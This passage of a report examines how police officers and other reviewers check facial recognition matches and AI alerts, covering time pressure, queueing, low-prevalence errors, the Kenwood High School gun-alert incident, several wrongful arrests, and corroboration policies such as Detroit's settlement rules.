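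General warnings about computers have not worked well. In Skitka's flight simulator experiments, telling students to check the computer made no significant difference, and a lesson on automation bias helped only partly. Officers who are warned that a system is sometimes wrong still have to judge whether it is wrong in a particular case.

A specific rule is more likely to work, because the officer does not need to spot the error to follow it. An officer who never arrests anyone on a match alone will look for other evidence even when the match seems perfect. The rule does not ensure that the officer interprets that evidence correctly, as Jager's theory about the licence shows.

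Experiencing wrong outputs might work better than being warned about them, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Research on consistently accurate systems suggests that people become less careful when they never encounter mistakes. So do the results from students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment who saw wrong labels only late in the task. Neither shows that a training course containing many wrong outputs would make officers more careful months later.

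Encountering mistakes also does not help people who cannot recognise them, like the participants who judged hard pairs of faces in the experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues. Officers who practise on difficult matches therefore need someone to tell them the correct answer after each one.

A force could give trainees 50 old facial recognition searches with known answers. Some of the result lists would include the offender, and others would include only a convincing lookalike with a high score. The trainees would decide what to do about each list and then immediately see whether they were right. The exercise needs plenty of correct matches, because otherwise trainees could do well by rejecting everything and would then throw away good leads in their real work. The instructor should score them on both the wrong matches they catch and the right ones they reject.

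## Time pressure, workload and rare errors

A trainee who practises on old searches in a classroom can take their time and knows that many of the matches are wrong. At work, the same officer may have only a few seconds before a passer-by disappears into a crowd, may face a queue of several hundred matches, or may go years without seeing a wrong one. Each of these conditions lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch, but in a different way, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Hiring more reviewers, for example, shortens the queue but means that each reviewer sees even fewer errors.

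### Seconds to compare two faces

People can compare two clear photographs quite quickly. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, reviews an experiment in which people were close to guessing when they saw the faces for a fifth of a second, but almost 90% accurate when they saw them for two seconds. Other experiments found some benefit from allowing eight or ten seconds, though in one of them the extra time helped only with pairs of different people.

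The thesis also tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. Fifty-six students judged 78 pairs of faces, which disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The time limit had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. They changed their answer on 8.2% of pairs with two seconds, 6.7% with five and 7.1% with ten. These differences could easily be due to chance.

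A shorter look made the students worse at seeing that two faces belonged to different people, the mistake that gets an innocent person stopped. Hurry therefore seems to weaken the reviewer's own judgement more than it increases reliance on the system. But a sample this small could miss a modest increase in reliance, and the students already relied on the system a good deal. When the system was wrong, students who had been "definitely" sure of their first answer still moved towards its answer 43% of the time. They also had an easier job than an officer who has to find the person in a moving crowd.

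### How officers handle live alerts

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, operators rejected 16. Officers pursued the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, the operators caught at most 16 of 30 errors, or 53%. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should stop whoever the system flagged.

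National guidance now calls for more preparation. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* says that trained staff will review alerts and decide whether to act on them. Each force must also write procedures that cover how to respond to an alert and how many people a deployment needs.

It is not always clear who decides whether to act. The Home Office's immigration officers have their own live face recognition policy (Immigration Enforcement, 2026), which describes its definitions as matching those of the police. In one passage, the engagement officer, who meets the person, decides with help from the operator at the screen. In another, the operator keeps "full control" and decides whether to act. If each thinks the other has made the comparison, it may not happen at all.

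The software has improved greatly since the trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* says the system falsely flagged 10 people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them black. Officers did not stop four of them. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none.

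Most of the progress since 2019 therefore seems to come from better software rather than better reviewers. If officers let those four people pass because they had spotted the error, they caught four of the ten false alerts before a stop. That 40% is no better than the operators' best possible record in the trials, though ten cases are too few for a reliable comparison. The conversation in the street then worked as a second check, because officers could learn things that the camera had not recorded. This check can also fail, as in Reno, where Jason Killinger's driving licence did not prevent his arrest.

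The Metropolitan Police has tested live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, with staff watching remotely and officers nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The article also reports plans for the West End and Soho. Remote staff could in principle watch several streets at once, and the number of alerts each of them handled would then matter as much as the seconds available for each alert.

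### A queue too long to check

If a system produces 60 alerts an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, each hour's alerts require 180 minutes of work, enough to fully occupy three reviewers. A single reviewer could give each alert only one minute.

Three reviewers are not really enough either, because alerts do not arrive evenly. Five may come in one minute and none in the next, and reviewers with no spare time can never clear a backlog. Call centres plan for this with a standard queueing formula, Erlang C. If alerts arrive at random and checks vary randomly around an average of three minutes, it gives these results:

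| Reviewers | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eventually almost all | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 51% | 92 seconds |
| 5 | 24% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 10% | 6 seconds |

A 92-second wait makes no difference to someone checking stored photographs, but after a live alert, a person walking at a normal pace would be almost 130 metres away before the check began.

A force that cannot pay for more reviewers can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold or shortening the watchlist. Immigration Enforcement's policy warns that trying only to recognise as many listed people as possible can produce "unmanageable false alerts". If the force does neither, reviewers will probably spend less time on each alert. This pressure may harm accuracy more than a fixed time limit per case. The Adelaide thesis cites research in which a deadline for a whole batch of faces harmed accuracy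 more than a strict limit on each pair.

Health insurance provides an extreme example of bulk approval. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not fit the diagnosis under Cigna's rules, and doctors signed the rejections in batches.

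Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 15,000 hours at three minutes each. Cigna objected that the software was a simple sorting tool and that the patients had already received their treatment. Both points may be true, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures were not evidence that the software had sorted the claims correctly.

Hospital doctors often do the opposite and dismiss computer warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were sensible, because the warnings often concerned trivial or well-known risks, but doctors who are used to overriding warnings can also dismiss one that matters, which is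 known as alert fatigue.

Adding staff may not fix alert fatigue. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders as they received more of them for each patient, especially repeated ones. Workload by itself had no clear effect. The clinicians seem to have accepted fewer because the reminders told them little, not just because they were busy.

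Police reviewers could get used to dismissing alerts from a gunshot detector that is usually wrong, or to accepting matches from a face recognition system that is usually right. In both cases, they can clear the queue by giving the usual answer.

### When almost every match is right

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger with pairs of faces, some of which showed two different people. Participants missed 25% of these mismatches when they made up half of all pairs, and almost 50% when they made up a tenth. Later research found the same effect in professionals.

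Fading attention is part of the explanation, since people who search for something rare miss it more often as time passes. But even a reviewer who stays fully alert will miss more errors if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible. In terms of signal detection theory, the criterion (the amount of resemblance a person requires before saying "match") that produces the most correct answers is

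ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / *d*,

where *p* is the share of matches that are wrong and *d* is the reviewer's sensitivity. When half the matches are wrong, the result is zero, which is a neutral standard. As wrong matches become rarer, the result becomes more negative and the reviewer accepts weaker resemblances. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2:

| Share of matches that are wrong | Wrong matches caught | Right matches accepted | Correct answers |
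|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faces apart in every row. In the bottom row, someone who accepted every match without looking would also be right 99% of the time.

A force that judges reviewers by their share of correct answers therefore encourages them to accept matches too readily. It could instead tell them how much worse it is to accept a wrong match than to reject a right one. If the first mistake counts as nine times as bad and 10% of matches are wrong, the best criterion returns to zero, and the reviewer again catches 84% of the wrong matches.

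Errors in London are rarer than in any row of the table. About one live alert in 208 was false in 2024–25, so an officer who handled 50 alerts a year would see a false one about every four years. Alerts of any kind can also be rare. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial, which produced one false match and no direct arrests. Those officers had no run of correct alerts to make them complacent, but they had to stay ready for an alert that almost never came.

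Mueller and colleagues tested whether software helps people find rare mismatches. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatched. Participants judged each pair without help and then again with advice from real software, which got every pair right. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

The advice made both groups better at telling matches from mismatches, by about the same amount. Copying the software's answers would have produced a perfect score, but nobody got every pair right. The group that saw only "match" or "mismatch" was more inclined to say "match" than the group that saw scores, and made more mistakes on the 16 mismatches. It was also too confident about pairs for which the software's answers were least certain.

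This bias appeared even in answers people gave before they saw the advice on a pair, and it was already strong in the first 40 pairs. Judging first still helps, but it does not fully protect a reviewer who has seen "match" dozens of times that morning and expects to see it again.

It is less clear how much of the bias came from the advice. A separate group of 111 people judged the same pairs without software and were about as inclined to say "match" as the group that saw only the software's verdict. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that the rarity of mismatches would have caused anyway.

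Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score, which conflicts with the case for hiding it from examiners. Hiding the software's whole answer is probably still better where a force can arrange it. But an officer who receives a live alert already knows the software's answer, and may do better with a score than with a bare "match". The experiment cannot settle this, because the software made no mistakes in it. People missed mismatches that the software had labelled correctly, whereas a police reviewer has to catch mismatches that the software has wrongly labelled as matches.

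Another way to counter the effect is to make errors less rare, by adding wrong matches with known answers to the reviewer's queue.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. A system called Omnilert, which searches footage from school cameras for guns, raised an alert. The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows what happened next:

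| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Officers drew their guns, ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to a lawsuit the teenagers filed on 17 November 2026.

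Omnilert's own staff are also supposed to review alerts before passing them on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The lawsuit alleges that these reviewers missed the error. The school system's reviewers then got it right within about two minutes, so a lack of time or skill on their part does not explain what followed.

The principal did not know about the cancellation. Omnilert had sent the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and 10 in the police department, according to an inspector general's report described by The Banner, a local news outlet. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

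The principal took the alert seriously and bypassed the people whose job was to check it, although fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts Omnilert had sent since 2023 required calling the police. Alert fatigue would have led the principal to ignore the alert. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention of a camera or a cancellation.

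A correct review works as a check only if the result reaches the people who act. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year. The training is the weakest of these remedies because it relies on a worried person remembering a procedure.

In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers, proposes changes that would make a cancellation harder to miss. The police dispatch system would record it automatically. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and would tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

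A school could also send each alert only to the reviewers until they confirm it. At Kenwood this would probably have prevented the incident. In a real shooting it could delay a warning by a minute or two, so a school would have to weigh that danger against the benefit of keeping many false alerts from spreading.

### Decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot

Risk scores, drafted statements and matches from stored photographs can usually wait, so nobody should act on them until a reviewer has finished checking them. When the review queue grows, a force should postpone searches for the least serious offences rather than shorten every check. It can also send difficult matches to a rested examiner the next morning, which is impossible with a live alert.

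When an officer has to respond within seconds, the police force can limit what the officer may do on an unchecked alert. A ten-second look may be enough to justify asking someone's name, but not arresting them. Once the person has stopped, most of the urgency is gone, and the officer can compare the pictures again and speak to the operator. Being stopped is still unpleasant, particularly for people whom the software wrongly flags more often, so a force should not treat the conversation as a harmless way to test a doubtful alert.

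An alert about a possible gun is harder to handle because people could die during a delay. But police can set off while someone checks the alert, as long as that person can reach them by radio before they arrive. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before that report, so a dispatcher who asked about its status could have called the officers off.

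## Checking a match against outside evidence

When a match comes from stored photographs, an investigator has time to find out whether the person in the picture could have committed the crime. The investigator can compare the two faces again or look for evidence unrelated to faces, such as phone records, a payment or an alibi. Police have accepted either as confirmation, but comparing the faces again usually adds very little.

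### Why a second look adds little

How useful a resemblance is as evidence depends on how the person became a suspect. If police suspect a man because he sold the stolen goods, and he also resembles the thief on camera, the resemblance is useful evidence, since most innocent sellers would not look like the thief. But face recognition software picks people because they resemble the offender. If the offender is not in the database, the top candidate is an innocent lookalike, and an officer who notices the likeness has learned almost nothing.

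Expertise does not remove this problem. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, a trained examiner had picked his photograph out of hundreds of candidates. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. These similarities were real, but they were not independent evidence of a match, because the software had selected the candidates for their resemblance to the suspect.

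Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the match is right ÷ chance of it if the match is wrong).

Suppose the odds that a match is right are even. The percentages in the middle columns below are assumptions, but they show the size of the difference.

| New evidence | Chance if the match is right | Chance if he is a lookalike | Probability that the match is right afterwards |
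|---|---|---|---|
| A second officer thinks the faces match | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| A witness picks him from a lineup built around the match | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| His phone was near the scene | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| His phone was in another city | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The officer and the witness together would raise the probability only to 59%, and even that assumes their mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because the same resemblance can fool both.

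The phone record is such strong evidence because the software did not select the man based on where he was that evening. It would be weaker if he lived around the corner from the scene, since his phone would often be nearby whether or not he was guilty. An investigator can test any piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the software had found a lookalike.

A correct match may not link the person to the crime. In July 2024, Miami police held Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The Washington Post reports that the software had correctly identified him in the bank's footage. He was there to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the day of the fraud, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the error, which no face examiner could have caught.

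Corroboration can also make a match much more useful. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used face recognition alongside phone location data and social media posts, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

### Lineups built around the match

In a photo lineup, a witness tries to pick out the offender from a picture of the suspect and pictures of "fillers", people known to be innocent. The software influences the result by choosing which suspect's picture goes in, so the lineup is not fully independent evidence, even if the witness knows nothing about the software.

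The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested, explains that police choose lineup fillers who resemble the suspect, while the software chose the suspect because he resembles the offender. An innocent suspect will therefore usually look more like the offender than any of the fillers do. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that many people could not tell such a lookalike from the offender and that "of course they're going to pick him."

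A witness's pick can be much weaker evidence when the suspect is a lookalike than in an ordinary lineup. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the five fillers do, witnesses still pick someone 60% of the time, but they pick the suspect in only a sixth of those cases, or 10% overall. A pick would then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, as in the table, a pick would raise it to only 55%.

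Better lineup procedure cannot fully solve this, because an honest, careful witness may still be wrong, but poor procedure makes it worse. After the search on a hooded face led St. Louis police to Christopher Gatlin, they showed a lineup to the victim, a security guard. He had told them that a brain injury left him remembering very little, according to The Washington Post. He first leaned towards another man, but switched to Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. A judge later barred prosecutors from using the identification, and they dropped the charges.

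Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. Their account of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police wanted for bank fraud, shows another way one match can look like several pieces of evidence. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. A detective in either of those counties could have taken this as a person's identification, backed by another police force, when the identification and the backing both came from the same search.

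### What police records show

The Washington Post investigated how often police arrest people on a face recognition match without corroborating it. Its reporters identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

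The 65% figure is the share of departments that had made at least one face recognition arrest without corroboration, not the share of face recognition arrests that lacked it. The 23 departments were not a random sample. They kept detailed records and agreed to share them, so they may have been more careful than the rest. Some departments denied arresting people on AI matches alone but did not provide documents to support this.

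Common sense is a weak check on a facial recognition match, because the software has selected the face for its likeness. Some defend these arrests by saying that officers can see for themselves that two pictures show the same person. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor for Florence, Kentucky, where police had arrested four people without independent corroboration, told the newspaper that officers should be able to use "common sense and available methods". One of the four pleaded guilty to theft, so an uncorroborated match can be right.

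The newspaper also examined all eight US wrongful arrests it knew of at the time. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the newspaper found police had not checked alibis in six cases and had failed to collect key evidence in five. They had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two.

Several of the missed checks would have been quick. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller than the suspect, as Yu and Wessler note. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. A detective could have cleared any of the three by asking what else would be true if the match was right.

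### Robert Dillon: a lineup and a missing search result

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The following August, police arrested Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024. The account below comes from Dillon's amended complaint, and no court has tested it yet.

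An officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted pictures of about that quality to a face recognition program. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." When the investigating officer called him, Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

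Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who had been busy during the incident but recognised the offender as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. People are usually better at recognising a face they have seen several times, so her mistake suggests that a lookalike can mislead even a witness who has seen the offender before.

The officer looked for outside evidence by asking for a search of number-plate readers across the surrounding county, covering the day of the incident and the days before and after. The readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles. This did not prove his innocence, since readers miss some cars and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's. But if the readers would have caught a visiting car 60% of the time, the result should have reduced a 50% chance of guilt to about 29%. It was also hard to see how a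 man living 300 miles away could be a regular customer.

According to the complaint, the officer told the judge about the 93% score and the lineup, but left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, where he lived and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The judge therefore saw two apparent confirmations and none of the contrary evidence. Dillon's lawyers also list steps that police never took, such as checking the restaurant's mobile ordering records, which might have identified the real offender.

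The police agencies gave different responses. Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to pursue a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face recognition system for agencies across Florida, told ABC News, in *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), that its training was clear and that the officer was wrong to rely solely on a search result. Dillon's amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

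The officer could answer that he did not rely solely on the search, because he also had the manager's identification. A rule against using a match as the only evidence is easy to satisfy if a lineup identification counts as other evidence.

### Alvi Choudhury: two pictures and no outside evidence

The English case involved even less checking. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, and a search of the Police National Database matched the CCTV image to Alvi Choudhury, who lived over 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. This account comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, who is pursuing a claim against the police. It does not include a response from either force.

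Gould believes that the officers who reviewed the match saw only a broad similarity between two men of Asian appearance. Choudhury had no convictions. His photograph was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest and was more than four years old. His distance from Milton Keynes did not rule him out as the burglar, but it should have prompted police to ask why he would have been there.

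The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. He had spent almost ten hours in custody by the time police released him. The officers' comparison worked because they saw him in person rather than in an old photograph, but it came too late to prevent the arrest. The burglary was not an emergency, so police could have arranged a voluntary interview or made enquiries in Southampton before arresting him.

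Gould also cites official test results for the database's software, in which the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. These rates apply to the test conditions, but they suggest that a match to an Asian man needs more support before police act on it. Comparing the faces again does not provide that extra support, because it is the same check everyone else gets, and it may be less reliable for Asian men.

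### Angela Lipps: an alibi that nobody checked

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to a series of bank frauds. In a lawsuit filed against the city and a detective in September 2026, she said that she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced the records.

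According to the complaint, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search on the photograph from a fake identity card that the fraudster had used, and the software returned a picture of Lipps from social media. The Fargo detective, who according to the complaint did not use the software himself, then sought a warrant.

The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. A search on the photograph could at best identify the person pictured, and police would still have to establish who was at the bank. Lipps says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage. If so, comparing her with the footage would have been a better check than comparing her with the card, and checking bank records would have been better than either.

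Police initially denied any wrongdoing. In March 2026, the police chief at the time admitted errors in the investigation and apologised to the community, though not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. The city declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026).

The match may not explain all of Lipps's time in jail. Her complaint acknowledges that Tennessee authorities held her for several months while they resolved alleged violations of her probation for earlier, unrelated offences. But she was arrested on the Fargo warrant, and she was still in jail when her own side produced the alibi evidence. Someone without a bank account, a lawyer or a job with regular hours might have struggled to prove an alibi.

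### What Osorio v. Kilmer decided

Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in the Kentucky case *Osorio v. Kilmer* that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, over Osorio's arrest in 2024 for allegedly trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

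*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search returned two different men, one in an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the other in a stranger's Facebook profile. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. If this report is right, the search results were themselves a warning, since the man at the bank could not have been both men.

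Judge Meredith focused on what Kilmer told the court that issued the warrant. ID Tech reports that the judge found "good reason" to believe the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. A judge who reads only that police have identified a suspect cannot ask how they did it. The same omission occurred in other cases. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", and Yu and Wessler say that Maryland police concealed their use of face recognition when they sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest.

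The ruling is narrower than the quotation about AI might make it seem. Kilmer had asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, and at that stage a court generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and evidence may show that he did more checking than Osorio alleges. The judge refused him qualified immunity only at that stage, so he may be able to raise it again once the facts are clearer.

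The court also did not have to decide how much corroboration is enough. An officer who adds a lineup, or writes that he compared the pictures himself, could argue that he had more than an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Dillon's lawsuit raises that harder question because the police in that case had a witness.

### "Investigative lead only"

Many police forces already tell officers to treat a match as an investigative lead, meaning a reason to look into someone but not to arrest them. Under a policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. The College of Policing gives similar guidance in England and Wales, according to Gould. Gatlin was jailed even though St. Louis had warned its officers that results were "nonscientific".

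The policy in Jacksonville Beach shows why such rules can fail. It calls results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but does not say how to make that determination. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough. The policy also did not require a supervisor to review the warrant application, or the officer to tell a judge about the image's quality.

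Lead-only policies are still better than nothing, although the Washington Post's results show that officers often ignore them. They give a supervisor a reason to send an officer back for more evidence, and they make it harder for an officer to claim afterwards that an arrest on a match alone was normal practice. No one can know how many wrongful arrests they have prevented, because prevented arrests don't lead to lawsuits.

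A stronger policy would define corroboration. It could require at least one piece of evidence that places the suspect at the scene or connects them to the offence, and that did not come from the search or from anyone who had seen its result. It would exclude lineups built around the match. It should also require officers to record contrary evidence and show it to the judge. Otherwise, an officer can meet the first requirement with one weak fact while withholding a strong alibi.

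Such a rule would prevent some correct arrests. A thief caught on camera may have left no fingerprints, paid in cash and carried no phone. Police might then know who probably did it but be unable to make an arrest. That seems acceptable for shoplifting. In a murder case, police could keep investigating and use the match to decide where to look.

### Detroit's stricter rules

Detroit has gone further than most cities in checking matches against outside evidence. Its police had wrongly arrested three people after face recognition searches: Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Woodruff in 2023. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, had estimated that the technology used alone would misidentify someone 96% of the time, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's lawsuit. His figure was a rough estimate, not a test result, but it is a good reason to check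 every match.

In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant for someone the software identified. Officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Indiana has a similar protection in state law, and ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants.

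Detroit's rule is better than an ordinary lead-only policy because it excludes the weak evidence that officers had relied on. Someone still has to decide whether other evidence is independent, so the rule will work best if supervisors and prosecutors ask where each fact came from.

Facial recognition searches in Detroit have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. That source is an AI-generated summary, so the figure needs to be confirmed against the police department's own records. Fewer searches expose fewer people to a false match. Officers may also have stopped running searches on poor images or for minor offences, though the total alone can't confirm this.

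The 91% fall in searches does not show that officers check the remaining matches better. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests happened within about three and a half years. If police had searched at a steady rate before the fall and nothing else had changed, the fall alone would reduce the expected number of wrongful arrests over a similar period to 0.27, with about a 76% chance of none. A few years without a new case would therefore be weak evidence that the corroboration rule works.

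The timing of the decline is also unclear, because a comparison with 2023 includes any drop before the settlement. Some searches may have moved elsewhere. Lazzaro notes that officers in places with restrictions have asked other agencies to run searches for them. Judging the rule itself would require Detroit to publish how many matches led to warrant requests and what other evidence officers had in each case.

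### How often this happens

The latest US count, from Dillon's amended complaint of July 2026, is 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in which police relied on an incorrect face recognition result. Yu and Wessler had named 14 people in April, including Jason Killinger, the truck driver arrested in Reno. The additional case appears to be that of Jalil Richardson, whom authorities took from North Carolina to Jacksonville and jailed for nearly three months.

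Totals differ because people count different things. The Washington Post's eight cases included Vernau, but Yu and Wessler leave him out, presumably because the software identified him correctly. Osorio is not on their list or among the cases named in Dillon's complaint. If Osorio's account is right, his case would bring the total to at least 16, or 17 with Vernau.

Supporters of the technology described Robert Williams's arrest as an isolated mistake, and even 17 known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. The original *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says the Florida system runs more than 8,000 searches a month. At that rate, it would have run over 650,000 in seven years. Even if these were the only searches in the country, fewer than one in 38,000 would have led to a known wrongful arrest.

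This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that most searches put an innocent person in jail. But it is weak evidence of how safe it is to arrest someone on a match, because most searches probably never lead to an arrest. Suppose 100,000 searches led to 2,000 arrests, 20 of them wrongful. Only one search in 5,000 would have led to a wrongful arrest, but one arrest in 100 would have been wrongful. Nobody has published the national number of arrests that follow matches, so the actual share of those arrests that are wrongful cannot be calculated.

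The number of wrongful arrests is also unknown. Police and prosecutors rarely reveal that they used face recognition, and at the time of the Washington Post's investigation only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to. A suspect who never learns about the search has no reason to challenge it. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He knew about the face recognition search and said the match was wrong, but the court denied him the records he needed to challenge it. The ACLU does not include his case in its count.

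Laboratory tests of facial recognition can't make up for a lack of outside evidence. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

Cases can also take years to become public. For six of the arrests in Dillon's complaint, the delay ranged from four months to almost five years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. The number of known arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably rise, even if police make no more mistakes.

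## Checking AI-written police documents

An AI-written arrest report may contain dozens of claims about who was present, what they said and what happened first, whereas a face match contains only one, that two pictures show the same person. The officer who signs the report vouches for every claim in it. No single phone record or alibi can settle them all, so the reviewer has to check them one by one.

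### Many claims and no warning signs

Suppose each statement in a draft has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. If the errors are independent, longer reports are much more likely to contain a mistake:

| Statements in the report | Drafts with at least one error | Reports with an error left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 6% |
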